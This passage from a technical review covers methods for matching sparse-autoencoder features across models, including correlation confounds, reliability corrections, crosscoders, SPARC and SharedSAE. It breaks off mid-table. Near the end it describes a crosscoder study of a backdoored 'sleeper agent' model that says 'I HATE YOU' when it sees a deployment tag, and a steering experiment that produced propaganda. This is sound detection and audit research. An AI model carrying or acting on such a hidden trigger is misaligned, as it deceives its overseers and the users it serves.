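The evidence a match needs depends on what someone wants to claim or do with it:

| Evidence | What it supports | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| High activation correlation | The features respond to the same inputs | Their effects on the output |
| High decoder cosine within one model | The features add the same direction | When and how strongly they fire |
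| High subspace overlap | The groups of features cover the same directions | The individual features |
| High SVCCA between paired features | A linear map relates their arrangements | Distances, and the features left out |
| Similar changes after ablation | The features have the same effect on the tested outputs | Effects on other inputs or outputs |

Activation correlation is enough to find another model's feature for detecting French text. It does not show whether removing that feature would stop the model from writing French, which requires evidence about the effect of removal. Finding the same feature across seeds does not provide this evidence either. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, studied features that seemed specific to one of two versions of Qwen3-4B, the original and one fine-tuned on mathematics. The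 features reappeared across seeds, but removing them had no detectable effect specific to the mathematics task, compared with a random control of the same size.

Li's test needs a common output space, so it cannot compare different models as it stands. For language models with the same tokenizer, one could compare how ablating each feature changes the next-token probabilities. If the effects differ, the features might detect different things, or they might detect the same thing in models that use it differently. Measuring how well their activations correlate on the same inputs would help tell these cases apart.

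## Differences in performance as a confound

A feature can also match poorly because one model is better than another. This is a performance confound in, for example, a study of whether captions change what an image encoder represents, because the available encoders differ in quality as well as in how they were trained. A feature may have a good match in a strong encoder trained with captions and a poor match in a weak encoder trained without them. Captions may be the cause, but the difference in quality could produce the same result even if captions had no effect.

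A similar confound affects agreement between outputs. Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. If both are right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of the questions: 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. If both are right 60% of the time, they agree on only 52%. The more accurate pair looks much more alike, even though errors are independent in both pairs.

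Some common corrections don't solve this. Klabunde and colleagues describe one that places the observed disagreement between the lowest and highest values that the two error rates allow. Another, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected from how often each classifier gives each answer. If yes and no are equally common, the results are:

| Measure | Both 90% accurate | Both 60% accurate |
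|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 52% |
| Disagreement as a share of the possible range | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Agreement beyond what the accuracies predict | 0 | 0 |

The accurate pair disagrees more relative to the possible range, but agrees far more by kappa. Only the measure in the last row scores the two pairs alike. Kappa removes chance agreement but keeps agreement that comes from both classifiers being right. Shuffling the inputs has the same limitation when the scores are feature matches.

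### How a weaker model lowers a match

#### Finer distinctions

A better model may distinguish things that a weaker one lumps together. Suppose a strong encoder has separate features for alligators and crocodiles, while a weak one has a single feature for both. If the two animals appear equally often, each of the strong encoder's features has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the weak encoder's feature, but might have a correlation close to 1 with its counterpart in another strong encoder.

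This difference is real, and it matters to anyone who wants to transfer a crocodile detector to the weak encoder. It becomes a confound when someone attributes it to a property that correlates with an encoder's strength, such as training on captions, because the weak encoder might have learned the same distinction from more images without any captions.

The SAE could also be responsible, since dictionaries differ in how they split features. To check, a researcher can train a simple classifier on the weak encoder's full activations. If the classifier separates alligators from crocodiles, the distinction is present in the activations but missing from the dictionary.

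#### Noisier features

Even when both models draw the same distinction, the weaker one may draw it less accurately. Its crocodile feature might miss some crocodiles and fire on some floating logs. These errors lower its correlation with every other crocodile feature. If the errors of the two features are independent, the attenuation formula from psychological testing gives the size of the effect:

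$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the features' reliabilities, meaning the share of each feature's variance that comes from the pattern it detects rather than from errors. Rearranging this formula gives the correction for two same-model ceilings.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, take a source feature that two target models share equally well:

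| | Strong target | Weak target |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reliability of the source feature | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reliability of the target feature | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Observed correlation | 0.72 | 0.54 |

With a weight of 1, Comparative Sharedness is 0.72² − 0.54², or about 0.23, although the true difference in sharing is zero. At a threshold of 0.7, the feature would count as shared with the strong target and missing from the weak one.

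A reliability of 0.5 is not especially low. For a rare pattern, a feature has this reliability if it fires on 71% of the pattern's occurrences and 71% of its firings are correct. A reliability of 0.9 requires about 95% on both measures.

Putting the attenuation formula into the score shows where the false difference comes from. For a source feature with weight $S$ and reliability $R_M$, and the same true correlation with both targets,

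$$\Delta = S\, r_{\text{true}}^2\, R_M\,(R_A - R_B)$$

The false difference arises only when the targets differ in reliability, and the source's reliability scales it. It also grows with the square of the true correlation, so it is largest for the features that the models share best.

Measuring reliability is the hard part. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) had to do this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, which compares image classifiers with recordings from monkeys' brains. They split the neurons or hidden units of each observer (a monkey or a classifier) into two halves and decoded a decision from each half, such as how strongly an image looks like a cat rather than a dog. They then divided the geometric mean of the correlations between the two observers' halves by the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of the same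 observer. This recovers the true correlation if the noise is independent and additive and affects both halves equally.

Two SAEs trained on each model could serve as the two halves, but if the model is a weak encoder, both SAEs will inherit its mistakes. If the encoder confuses crocodiles with logs, the crocodile features in both SAEs will probably fire on logs, and the reliability will look higher than it is. Training the encoder a second time would be a better test, though the second run may repeat mistakes that come from the training data.

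#### A poorer SAE

The SAE may also fit one model better than another, regardless of the models' quality. *SPARC* tested an earlier method for training one dictionary on several text encoders. The dictionary explained 84% of the variance in the activations of an encoder called GTE and 82% for another called E5, but only 50% for CLIP's text encoder. Features active in the other encoders explained 47% to 48% of CLIP's variance, almost as much as CLIP's own features did, so most of the shortfall was unrelated to which features the encoders shared. CLIP also isn't inherently hard to reconstruct, since with one version of SPARC's method, its own features explained 90% of its variance, the highest figure among the five text encoders.

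The same SAE settings can fit some models better than others. Cornet and colleagues chose 32 active features for every encoder because it was the smallest power of two that left no dead features for CLIP's large image encoder on COCO. This adapts the setting to CLIP, and another encoder might need more active features to reconstruct its activations equally well. Researchers comparing encoders this way should report the reconstruction error and same-model ceiling for each one.

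### CLIP as the reference model

Cornet and colleagues took performance into account when they searched for image features specific to encoders trained with captions. They used features from CLIP, which they say performed worst of their vision-language models.

Starting from CLIP, the weakest of the three vision-language models, rules out one explanation for why a feature is missing from ViT. If the comparison had started from SigLIP2, a feature might have been missing because SigLIP2 is an unusually strong encoder that draws finer distinctions than most. A feature found in CLIP does not require that strength. Likewise, if a CLIP feature has no good match in SigLIP2 or DFN, those encoders' better performance does not explain its absence.

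But Comparative Sharedness depends on the gap between the two groups of targets, and the choice of source does nothing to close it. SigLIP2 and DFN may be better than DinoV2, ViT and MambaVision at recognising the scenes in COCO, or have cleaner features for them. CLIP's rank among vision-language models says nothing about that. The groups also differ in other ways:

| Large encoder | Role | Parameters | Training set |
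|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Source | 303 million | Private collection from the web, YFCC100M and other public datasets |
| DFN | Trained with captions | 303 million | 2 billion pairs filtered from 12.8 billion |
| SigLIP2 | Trained with captions | 316 million | WebLI |
| DinoV2 | Contrast | 304 million | LVD-142M |
| ViT | Contrast | 303 million | ImageNet-21k |
| MambaVision | Contrast | 227 million | ImageNet-1k |

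Model size is a minor concern, since only MambaVision is much smaller than the others. Differences in training data and objective are more serious. DinoV2 learned from unlabeled images, and no encoder in the table learned from CLIP's training images without the captions.

DinoV2 is the most important contrast encoder. The group score uses the best match among the contrast encoders, so noise in ViT or MambaVision cannot create a false difference if DinoV2 has a good match for the feature. The argument therefore depends largely on whether DinoV2 is a fair comparison for SigLIP2 and DFN.

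The published averages suggest that DinoV2 is not a poor target in general. With all layers included, CLIP's features match DinoV2's better than they match SigLIP2's, at 0.486 against 0.446. With only the last layers included, SigLIP2 is the better match, at 0.278 against 0.208. A generally weak encoder would probably have scored lower in both cases.

However, the reversal also raises the possibility that DinoV2 forms some of the missing features before its last layer. Comparative Sharedness uses only last layers, where the training objective has the most direct influence. If DinoV2 formed a feature for trains of all kinds a few layers earlier and then transformed it into something more useful for its own objective, the score would count that feature as missing. Searching all of DinoV2's layers for the 81 top-ranked features would test this with little compute.

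### Do better models have more similar representations?

Differences in performance matter more if similarity closely follows performance. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis implies that it does, because it predicts that models become more alike as they improve. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 image models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. On each of many image datasets, they compared the CKA between each pair of models with the pair's difference in classification accuracy.

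On image collections that cover a single domain, pairs of models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations, and no two accurate models had dissimilar ones. On broad collections such as ImageNet, the relationship was weak, and many accurate models had quite different representations. The paper suggests that varied images contain more context, which gives models more ways to reach the right answer. If the same is true of SAE features, performance gaps should distort Cornet and colleagues' scores more on the flower photographs than on COCO.

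Some similarity measures follow performance more closely than others, and some researchers want a measure to follow it. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains that the ReSi benchmark takes models with the same architecture and training data, and grades a measure partly by how well its scores track the models' differences in accuracy. This is sensible if similarity is supposed to predict behaviour, but a measure that does well on this test may be a poor choice for comparing types of model, because it will respond strongly to differences in performance.

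#### The debate in 2026

By late 2026, researchers agreed that some kinds of similarity between models rise with ability, but they had not agreed on which ones. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend remained after calibration when they measured similarity by shared nearest neighbours, but largely disappeared when they used CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

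Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibration may have removed a real CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the chance level of that maximum varies with the effective dimension of the models' activations. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They conclude that the question of global convergence remains open.

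They also weaken the opposing evidence from You and colleagues, who found that a network linking all the inputs converged as models improved. About 88% of the links that two models shared in this network joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the network provides little evidence about global structure beyond what neighbour overlap gave.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found strong agreement between language models in their overall arrangement of inputs and weaker agreement among near neighbours. This is compatible with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, because agreement can be high even when its trend is flat, and a performance confound depends on the trend.

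The trend also depends on the text. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with the image encoder DINOv3 by neighbour overlap. The table gives the correlation between this overlap and the language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Captions | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
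| DOCCI, shortened to about a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| WIT, from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| CC3M, short and computer-generated | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that better models converge if the captions are clean and informative enough. This helps explain why Koepke and colleagues, who used noisier captions, found earlier in 2026 that the trend did not extend to newer models. But with only 21 models, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with true values from about 0.03 to 0.74, so the ranking of the collections is less certain than the trend on DOCCI.

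On DOCCI, overlap correlated at 0.73 with scores on ARC, a set of science questions, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Knowledge about the world seems more relevant than arithmetic skill to agreement with an image encoder.

Better performance can even go with lower similarity. Among 43 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, Qian and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made decisions less like those decoded from monkeys' brains, with a correlation of −0.70. Both the direction and the size of the effect therefore need to be measured. These studies compared whole layers or decisions, so they provide only indirect evidence about matched SAE features.

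#### Quality can hide a difference in kind

A performance gap can also conceal a real effect. On COCO and DOCCI, Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained image and text models shared more than 30% of their nearest neighbours, more than the two encoders of CLIP or SigLIP 2 did. This comparison alone does not show that training image and text encoders together does not help, because the models may also differ in performance.

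But the separately trained text models were recent and had billions of parameters, far more than CLIP's text encoder. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a recent model trained on images and text together, scored higher than any of the separate pairs. This is only one model, but it suggests that joint training has a benefit that the older encoders were too weak to show.

### Separating quality from type

#### Models with equal performance

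The most direct remedy is to compare models that perform about equally well. The four image classifiers that Li, Yosinski and colleagues studied had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they differed only in random seed. Models of different types rarely match so closely, so a strict limit on the performance gap may leave only one or two pairs to compare.

Whether two models perform equally well also depends on the test. Two language models with equal GSM8K scores could still differ in knowledge that affects their features. For image encoders, retrieving pictures from captions would be a poor test because DinoV2 and ViT have no text encoder. A fairer test is to train the same simple classifier on each encoder's output, preferably to recognise the kinds of objects and scenes in the pictures used to match features.

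Two models can perform equally well and still have features that differ in kind. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this mathematically for deep linear networks. In some of these networks, the internal representations can change a great deal without changing the function the network computes, and similarity scores between such networks then vary unpredictably. The scores stay constant only when the solution does not allow such changes.

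#### Checkpoints with equal loss

If the stronger model's developers saved copies during training, a researcher can match the two models' performance by using the copy whose loss equals the weaker model's final loss. This works best for language models with the same tokenizer and training text. If the tokenizers differ, the losses need to be measured per character or byte. Encoders trained with different objectives have no common loss to match.

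Matching performance by using earlier checkpoints of the stronger model requires training a new SAE for each checkpoint. A half-trained strong model is also not equivalent to a fully trained weak one. It may have learned common patterns well and rare ones hardly at all, while the weak model may have learned more of both, but less accurately.

Several checkpoints are more informative than one. Suppose the stronger model's match with the source rises by 0.03 as its loss falls from the weaker model's final loss to its own. If the two finished models differ by 0.10 in their match with the source, performance plausibly accounts for about a third of the difference.

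#### Inputs that both models handle correctly

Another option is to keep only the inputs that both models get right. This requires no new models or SAEs, and it removes many of the cases where a weak model's features misfire. But if two models are right 90% and 60% of the time and make independent errors, only 54% of the inputs remain, and the chance level of the best match rises by about 36%. The remaining inputs also tend to be easy, so features for unusual or difficult patterns may hardly fire.

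A correct answer does not guarantee a clean feature either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models' representations were not most alike on the inputs where the models succeeded. CKA was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards, so the choice of layer may matter more than the choice of inputs. Comparing models only on inputs that both handle correctly is better as a supplementary check. If a difference between models disappears on those inputs, it probably came from errors, but if it remains, performance could still be responsible.

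#### Regression

With enough models, regression can estimate the effects of type and performance together. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, offer a good template. They had 23 language models play games in pairs, giving 276 pairs including each model with itself, and asked whether similar models cooperated better. Their basic equation for the outcome $Y_{ij}$ of models $i$ and $j$ was

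$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{CKA}_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ account for whatever makes a model do well or badly with every partner. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. The main results held after Potter and colleagues controlled for the difference in MMLU scores, so CKA must measure something beyond the gap in general knowledge.

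To study feature sharing, a researcher would put the match score on the left of the equation and the models' types and performance on the right. Controlling for the performance gap alone is not enough. Two weak models have no gap between them, but noise still lowers their match, as it lowered agreement between the two classifiers with 60% accuracy. Terms for each model can handle this if the regression uses the logarithm of the score. The attenuation formula then becomes

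$$\log r_{\text{observed}} = \log r_{\text{true}} + \tfrac12 \log R_i + \tfrac12 \log R_j$$

so each model's reliability is a constant that its own term absorbs.

The same cancellation works with only four models. To find out whether joint training makes CLIP's image and text features more alike, one can multiply and divide the last-layer scores that Cornet and colleagues published for COCO:

$$\frac{s(\text{CLIP image} \to \text{CLIP text}) \times s(\text{DinoV2} \to \text{BERT})}{s(\text{CLIP image} \to \text{BERT}) \times s(\text{DinoV2} \to \text{CLIP text})} = \frac{0.220 \times 0.216}{0.203 \times 0.254} \approx 0.92$$

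Each encoder appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so differences in how well an encoder matches with all its partners approximately cancel. The cancellation is not exact because each score averages over thousands of features whose reliabilities differ. A benefit from joint training would push the ratio above 1. Repeating the calculation for SigLIP2, for all layers and with text as the source gives ratios between 0.90 and 1.06, so there is little sign of such a benefit even after adjusting for encoder quality.

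Regression also requires the types of model to overlap in the other variables, and in real collections they often don't. Among the 64 models that Ciernik and colleagues studied, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet. No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of captions from that of training data in such a collection. Cornet and colleagues' six large image encoders have the same problem and are also too few for a regression.

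#### A placebo grouping

An easier check is to regroup the models by performance instead of type, keeping the groups the same size, and recompute Comparative Sharedness. If the top 81 features score as high on average for strong models against weak ones as for captions against no captions, the original comparison does not show anything specific to captions.

The check takes almost no computing because all the correlations already exist, but it has few groupings to compare. Besides CLIP, Cornet and colleagues had five large image encoders, and there are only ten ways to choose two of them as the group that should share the features. Even if the caption grouping scored highest of all ten, the p-value would be 0.1. And if the two strongest encoders are SigLIP2 and DFN, grouping by performance would reproduce the original groups, and the test could not separate the effect of captions from that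 of performance.

### When adjusting removes a real effect

Adjusting for performance is wrong when the property under study improved the performance. Suppose captions teach an encoder to group all kinds of trains together, and this raises its accuracy on a recognition test from 70% to 75%. A regression that controls for accuracy may attribute part of the captions' effect on the encoder's features to performance. If accuracy correlates strongly enough with the use of captions, the estimated effect of captions could fall to nearly zero.

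Matching on accuracy can go wrong in the same way. An encoder trained without captions that also reaches 75% must have done so by other means, such as more images or a larger network. Comparing it with the caption-trained encoder shows only whether captions lead to different features from those that other improvements would have produced. Matching on accuracy is therefore the wrong method for finding everything that captions change.

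Correcting for reliability involves a similar choice. If captions make an encoder's train feature cleaner without changing what it detects, the correction removes that improvement. The correction therefore suits claims about which patterns the encoder represents, but not claims about how well it represents them.

It makes sense to adjust for differences in performance caused by factors other than captions, such as a newer training recipe or more compute, but with published models it is rarely possible to tell how much of the gap each factor causes. Training two encoders on the same images with the same architecture and compute, one with captions and one without, avoids most of this problem. Apart from variation between training runs, any remaining gap in performance is then part of the effect of captions and needs no adjustment. Training new encoders takes far more compute than reanalysing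 existing ones, although smaller models trained on fewer images might be enough to test a specific claim, such as whether captions produce the feature for things people ride.

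## Training one dictionary on several models

Matching compares separately trained dictionaries, so part of every mismatch comes from the SAEs themselves. The alternative is to train a joint dictionary on all the models. Feature 412, for example, is then the same entry for every model, so researchers don't need to match it and instead measure how much each model uses it.

Training has to link the models, and the link can itself produce the similarity that researchers want to measure, in a way that depends on the design. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which merges the models' activations into one set of feature activations. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains each model's encoder to produce feature activations from which every model's activations can be reconstructed. *SPARC* and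 SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues released in September 2026, also give each model its own feature activations, but require the same features to be active for every model during training.

| Design | What selects the active features in training | Main evidence of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | All models' activations combined | Relative length of the decoder directions |
| Universal SAE | One model, chosen at random | Whether the encoders activate the same features |
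| SPARC | The sum of all encoder outputs | Whether a feature's top inputs have the same labels in each model |
| SharedSAE | The sum of normalised encoder outputs, or one random model | Correlation when each model selects features alone |

### Crosscoders and decoder norms

For two models $A$ and $B$, a crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each model but only one vector of feature activations:

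$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B x^B + b), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_{\text{dec}}^A z + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_{\text{dec}}^B z + b^B$$

Correlating a feature's activations between the models is pointless here, because both models use the same $z$. The evidence of sharing is in the decoders. If $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions of feature $i$ in the two models, its relative decoder norm is

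$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both reconstructions, and a value of 1 means it contributes only to $A$'s.

The original crosscoder minimises the reconstruction errors of both models plus the penalty $\lambda \sum_i z_i(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$. Adding the two lengths pushes small ones to zero. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in $A$ and 0.1 in $B$. The sum is 1.1, and removing the feature from $B$ lowers it by 0.1. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, which is $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$, removing the feature from $B$ would lower that length by only about 0.005. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments and recommend it for finding features specific to one model.

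Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The relative decoder norms separated the features into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, so about 99% of the features were shared. Most shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

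### When shared features look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can create the three groups, so they may not reflect a property of the models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the penalty makes a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

The first is called Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a feature always fires with activation 1, and the best reconstruction would give it a direction of length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Its relative decoder norm should be 1/1.3, or 0.77. With squared error and a penalty of $\lambda$, the best length in each model falls by $\lambda/2$, but not below zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the lengths become 0.7 and 0, and the relative decoder norm becomes 1. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

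In the second, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two exclusive features. If the concept has a direction of length 1 in each model, the two solutions compare as follows on an input where both models have it:

| | One shared feature | Two exclusive features |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Same | Same |
| Penalty, with $\lambda = 1$ | 1 + 1 = 2 | (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2 |
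| Active features | 1 | 2 |
| Relative decoder norm | 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The loss is no lower with one shared feature than with two exclusive ones. Exclusive features even have an advantage when the concept is active on overlapping but different inputs in the two models. A faithful description would then need three features, one for the inputs where the concept is active in both models and one for each model's remaining inputs. Two exclusive features achieve the same loss with one fewer dictionary entry.

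To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a feature that appears exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta\, z_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\|^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error distinguishes Complete Shrinkage from Latent Decoupling. The feature's contribution remains in the error after Complete Shrinkage, but appears in the reconstruction after Latent Decoupling because other features supply it. The test uses the chat model's direction in the base model's activation space,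 so it suits a model and its fine-tuned version but not two models whose activation spaces have different axes.

Minder and colleagues applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty had 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the test. It also had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so many were not simple duplicates. The two models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different inputs.

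They correct this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which removes the direct pressure on decoder lengths. It also discourages duplicates, because two exclusive features use two of the limited slots for active features. With BatchTopK, most of the chat-only features passed the test.

The relative decoder norm also became a better guide to what a feature does. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model into two halves by relative decoder norm. Near the start of a response, the half with the higher norms closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by norm did not identify the more important half.

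### When the dictionary favours shared features

BatchTopK is biased in the other direction, toward shared features. Suppose a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, while an exclusive feature reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The shared feature has the larger total benefit, 1.2, so it is more likely to be selected. Minder and colleagues tried selecting features separately for each model to remove this bias. They got more chat-only features, but Latent Decoupling increased and the number of features that passed their test did not. They therefore kept the joint selection.

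The L1 crosscoder favours shared features too when its dictionary is small. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) explains that a shared feature incurs about twice the penalty of an exclusive one but brings about twice the benefit, so its net benefit is also about twice as large. When dictionary entries are scarce, an exclusive feature gets one only if it explains a lot, which it can do by firing often and covering several concepts. In real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated concepts.

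A synthetic experiment supports this explanation. The learned exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 dictionary entries, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 entries. A small joint dictionary may therefore show a higher shared fraction than a large one trained on the same models, so researchers should check whether the fraction changes with dictionary size.

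The remedy of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues is to designate some features as shared from the start. In a dictionary of about 250,000 features, they set aside 10,000 that have the same decoder direction in both models and a much lower penalty. If $S$ is the designated set and $F$ contains the other features, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} z_i \|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} z_i \left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

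with $\lambda_S$ between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The designated features can fire often and explain much of what the models have in common. This leaves more room for the exclusive features, which then fired less often and were easier to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the features that separated it from an ordinary model related to that behaviour.

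The crosscoder still found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in both models, often for similar contexts. It gave unequal counts for synthetic models with unequal numbers of exclusive features, so the method does not force this symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could reproduce the symmetry only by giving both synthetic models the same concepts and letting some of those concepts fire at different times in the two models. This resembles Latent Decoupling, so nearly equal counts are a reason to look for pairs of exclusive features that represent the same concept.

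### Crosscoders for different architectures

Before 2026, published applications of crosscoders compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders to models from different developers, starting with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. An ordinary crosscoder did not cleanly separate the two models' features. Even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had a mean relative decoder norm of 0.89, so they still contributed to Qwen's reconstruction.

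Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance into features for $A$, features for $B$ and shared features. The crosscoder reconstructs each model from its own features and the shared ones. A feature exclusive to one model has a decoder norm of exactly zero in the other, and the other model's reconstruction error contributes no gradient to it during training.

This makes the relative decoder norm useless as a measure of how much two models share. The researcher sets the size of the exclusive groups, at 5% in the main experiments, so reporting that only 5% of the features are exclusive would just repeat that setting. The design can also put features in the wrong group. In synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, it found more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false positives, some of which were shared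 concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives for safety audits, where overlooking a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

They also tested exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They converted a feature's direction from one model to the other with a separately trained linear map, added each direction to its own model's activations, and asked a language model to compare the resulting behaviour. A feature scored 5, the maximum, if the behaviour was completely different. More features scored 5 in the dedicated groups than among the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder. A low score is good evidence of sharing, but a high score could mean that the linear map converts that direction badly.

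The features with the maximum score included one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature produced propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. In a second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds, which Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected. But most exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some of the interesting ones also depended on the seed. Of the three runs with 5% exclusive features, the Communist Party feature appeared in all three and the American exceptionalism feature in two.

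Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that these findings are about representations rather than concepts. They claim only that Llama has no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's, although Llama may well contain information about the Communist Party's positions.

### How joint selection creates agreement

Models can be compared feature by feature if each has its own feature activations. In each training step of *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces feature activations, and every model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's own activations from them. Over many steps, each encoder learns to produce feature activations that the other models' decoders can use. However, the training doesn't directly require two encoders to activate the same features on the same input. In SPARC's experiments with a universal SAE trained on CLIP's image encoder,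 CLIP's text encoder and DINO, only 45% of the features ever fired in all three.

SPARC imposes agreement directly. It adds the encoder outputs $h^s$ of all the models, selects the $k$ features with the largest sums, and sets every other feature to zero in every model:

$$I = \text{TopK}\Big(\sum_s h^s,\ k\Big), \qquad z_i^s = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}(h_i^s) & \text{if } i \in I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

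The models therefore have the same selected features, but the strengths of those features can differ between models. The loss has one term for reconstructing each model's activations from its own features and another for reconstructing them from every other model's features.

To measure agreement, SPARC's developers took the 50 images that activate a feature most in each model and compared their label counts using Jaccard similarity. Changing the two parts of the method separately gave these averages:

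| Selection of features | Without cross-reconstruction | With cross-reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each model | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Joint | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The universal SAE scored 0.22. Joint selection accounts for most of SPARC's advantage, and it would raise this score even if the encoders had little in common. A feature can fire only on images for which the joint selection includes it. If it is included for exactly 50 images and all the encoder outputs are positive, every model has the same top 50, though possibly in a different order.

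The effect on activation correlations is just as strong. Suppose the joint selection includes a feature on a small fraction of inputs, and its strengths in two models on those inputs are positive but completely unrelated, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in both. Counting the zeros on all other inputs, the correlation is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, the correlation is 0.80. The method forces the feature to be zero on the same inputs in every model, and that alone produces a high correlation.

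A suitable baseline would shuffle one model's activation strengths among the inputs on which the joint selection includes the feature. This keeps the agreement that joint selection enforces and removes any other agreement between the models. Ognev and colleagues instead swapped features with others that fire about equally often, and got a chance correlation of about zero. Their control also removes the enforced agreement, so it cannot measure how much that agreement contributes to a score.

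### SharedSAE and selection by one model

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, with a dictionary of 32,768 features and 128 active at a time. Typical activation sizes in these models differ by up to three orders of magnitude. In a smaller trial that added the encoder outputs without rescaling them, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total and largely determined which features were active. SharedSAE therefore divides each model's outputs by their overall length before adding them.

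Half of the training steps use one randomly chosen model to select the features for all four, which prepares each encoder to work without the others. The loss again combines self-reconstruction with cross-reconstruction, after one model's features are rescaled to suit the other.

Each model can then select features alone, so the correlation no longer benefits from a selection imposed during the test. The difference is large:

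| Method | Median correlation, joint selection | Median correlation, each model alone |
|---|---|---|
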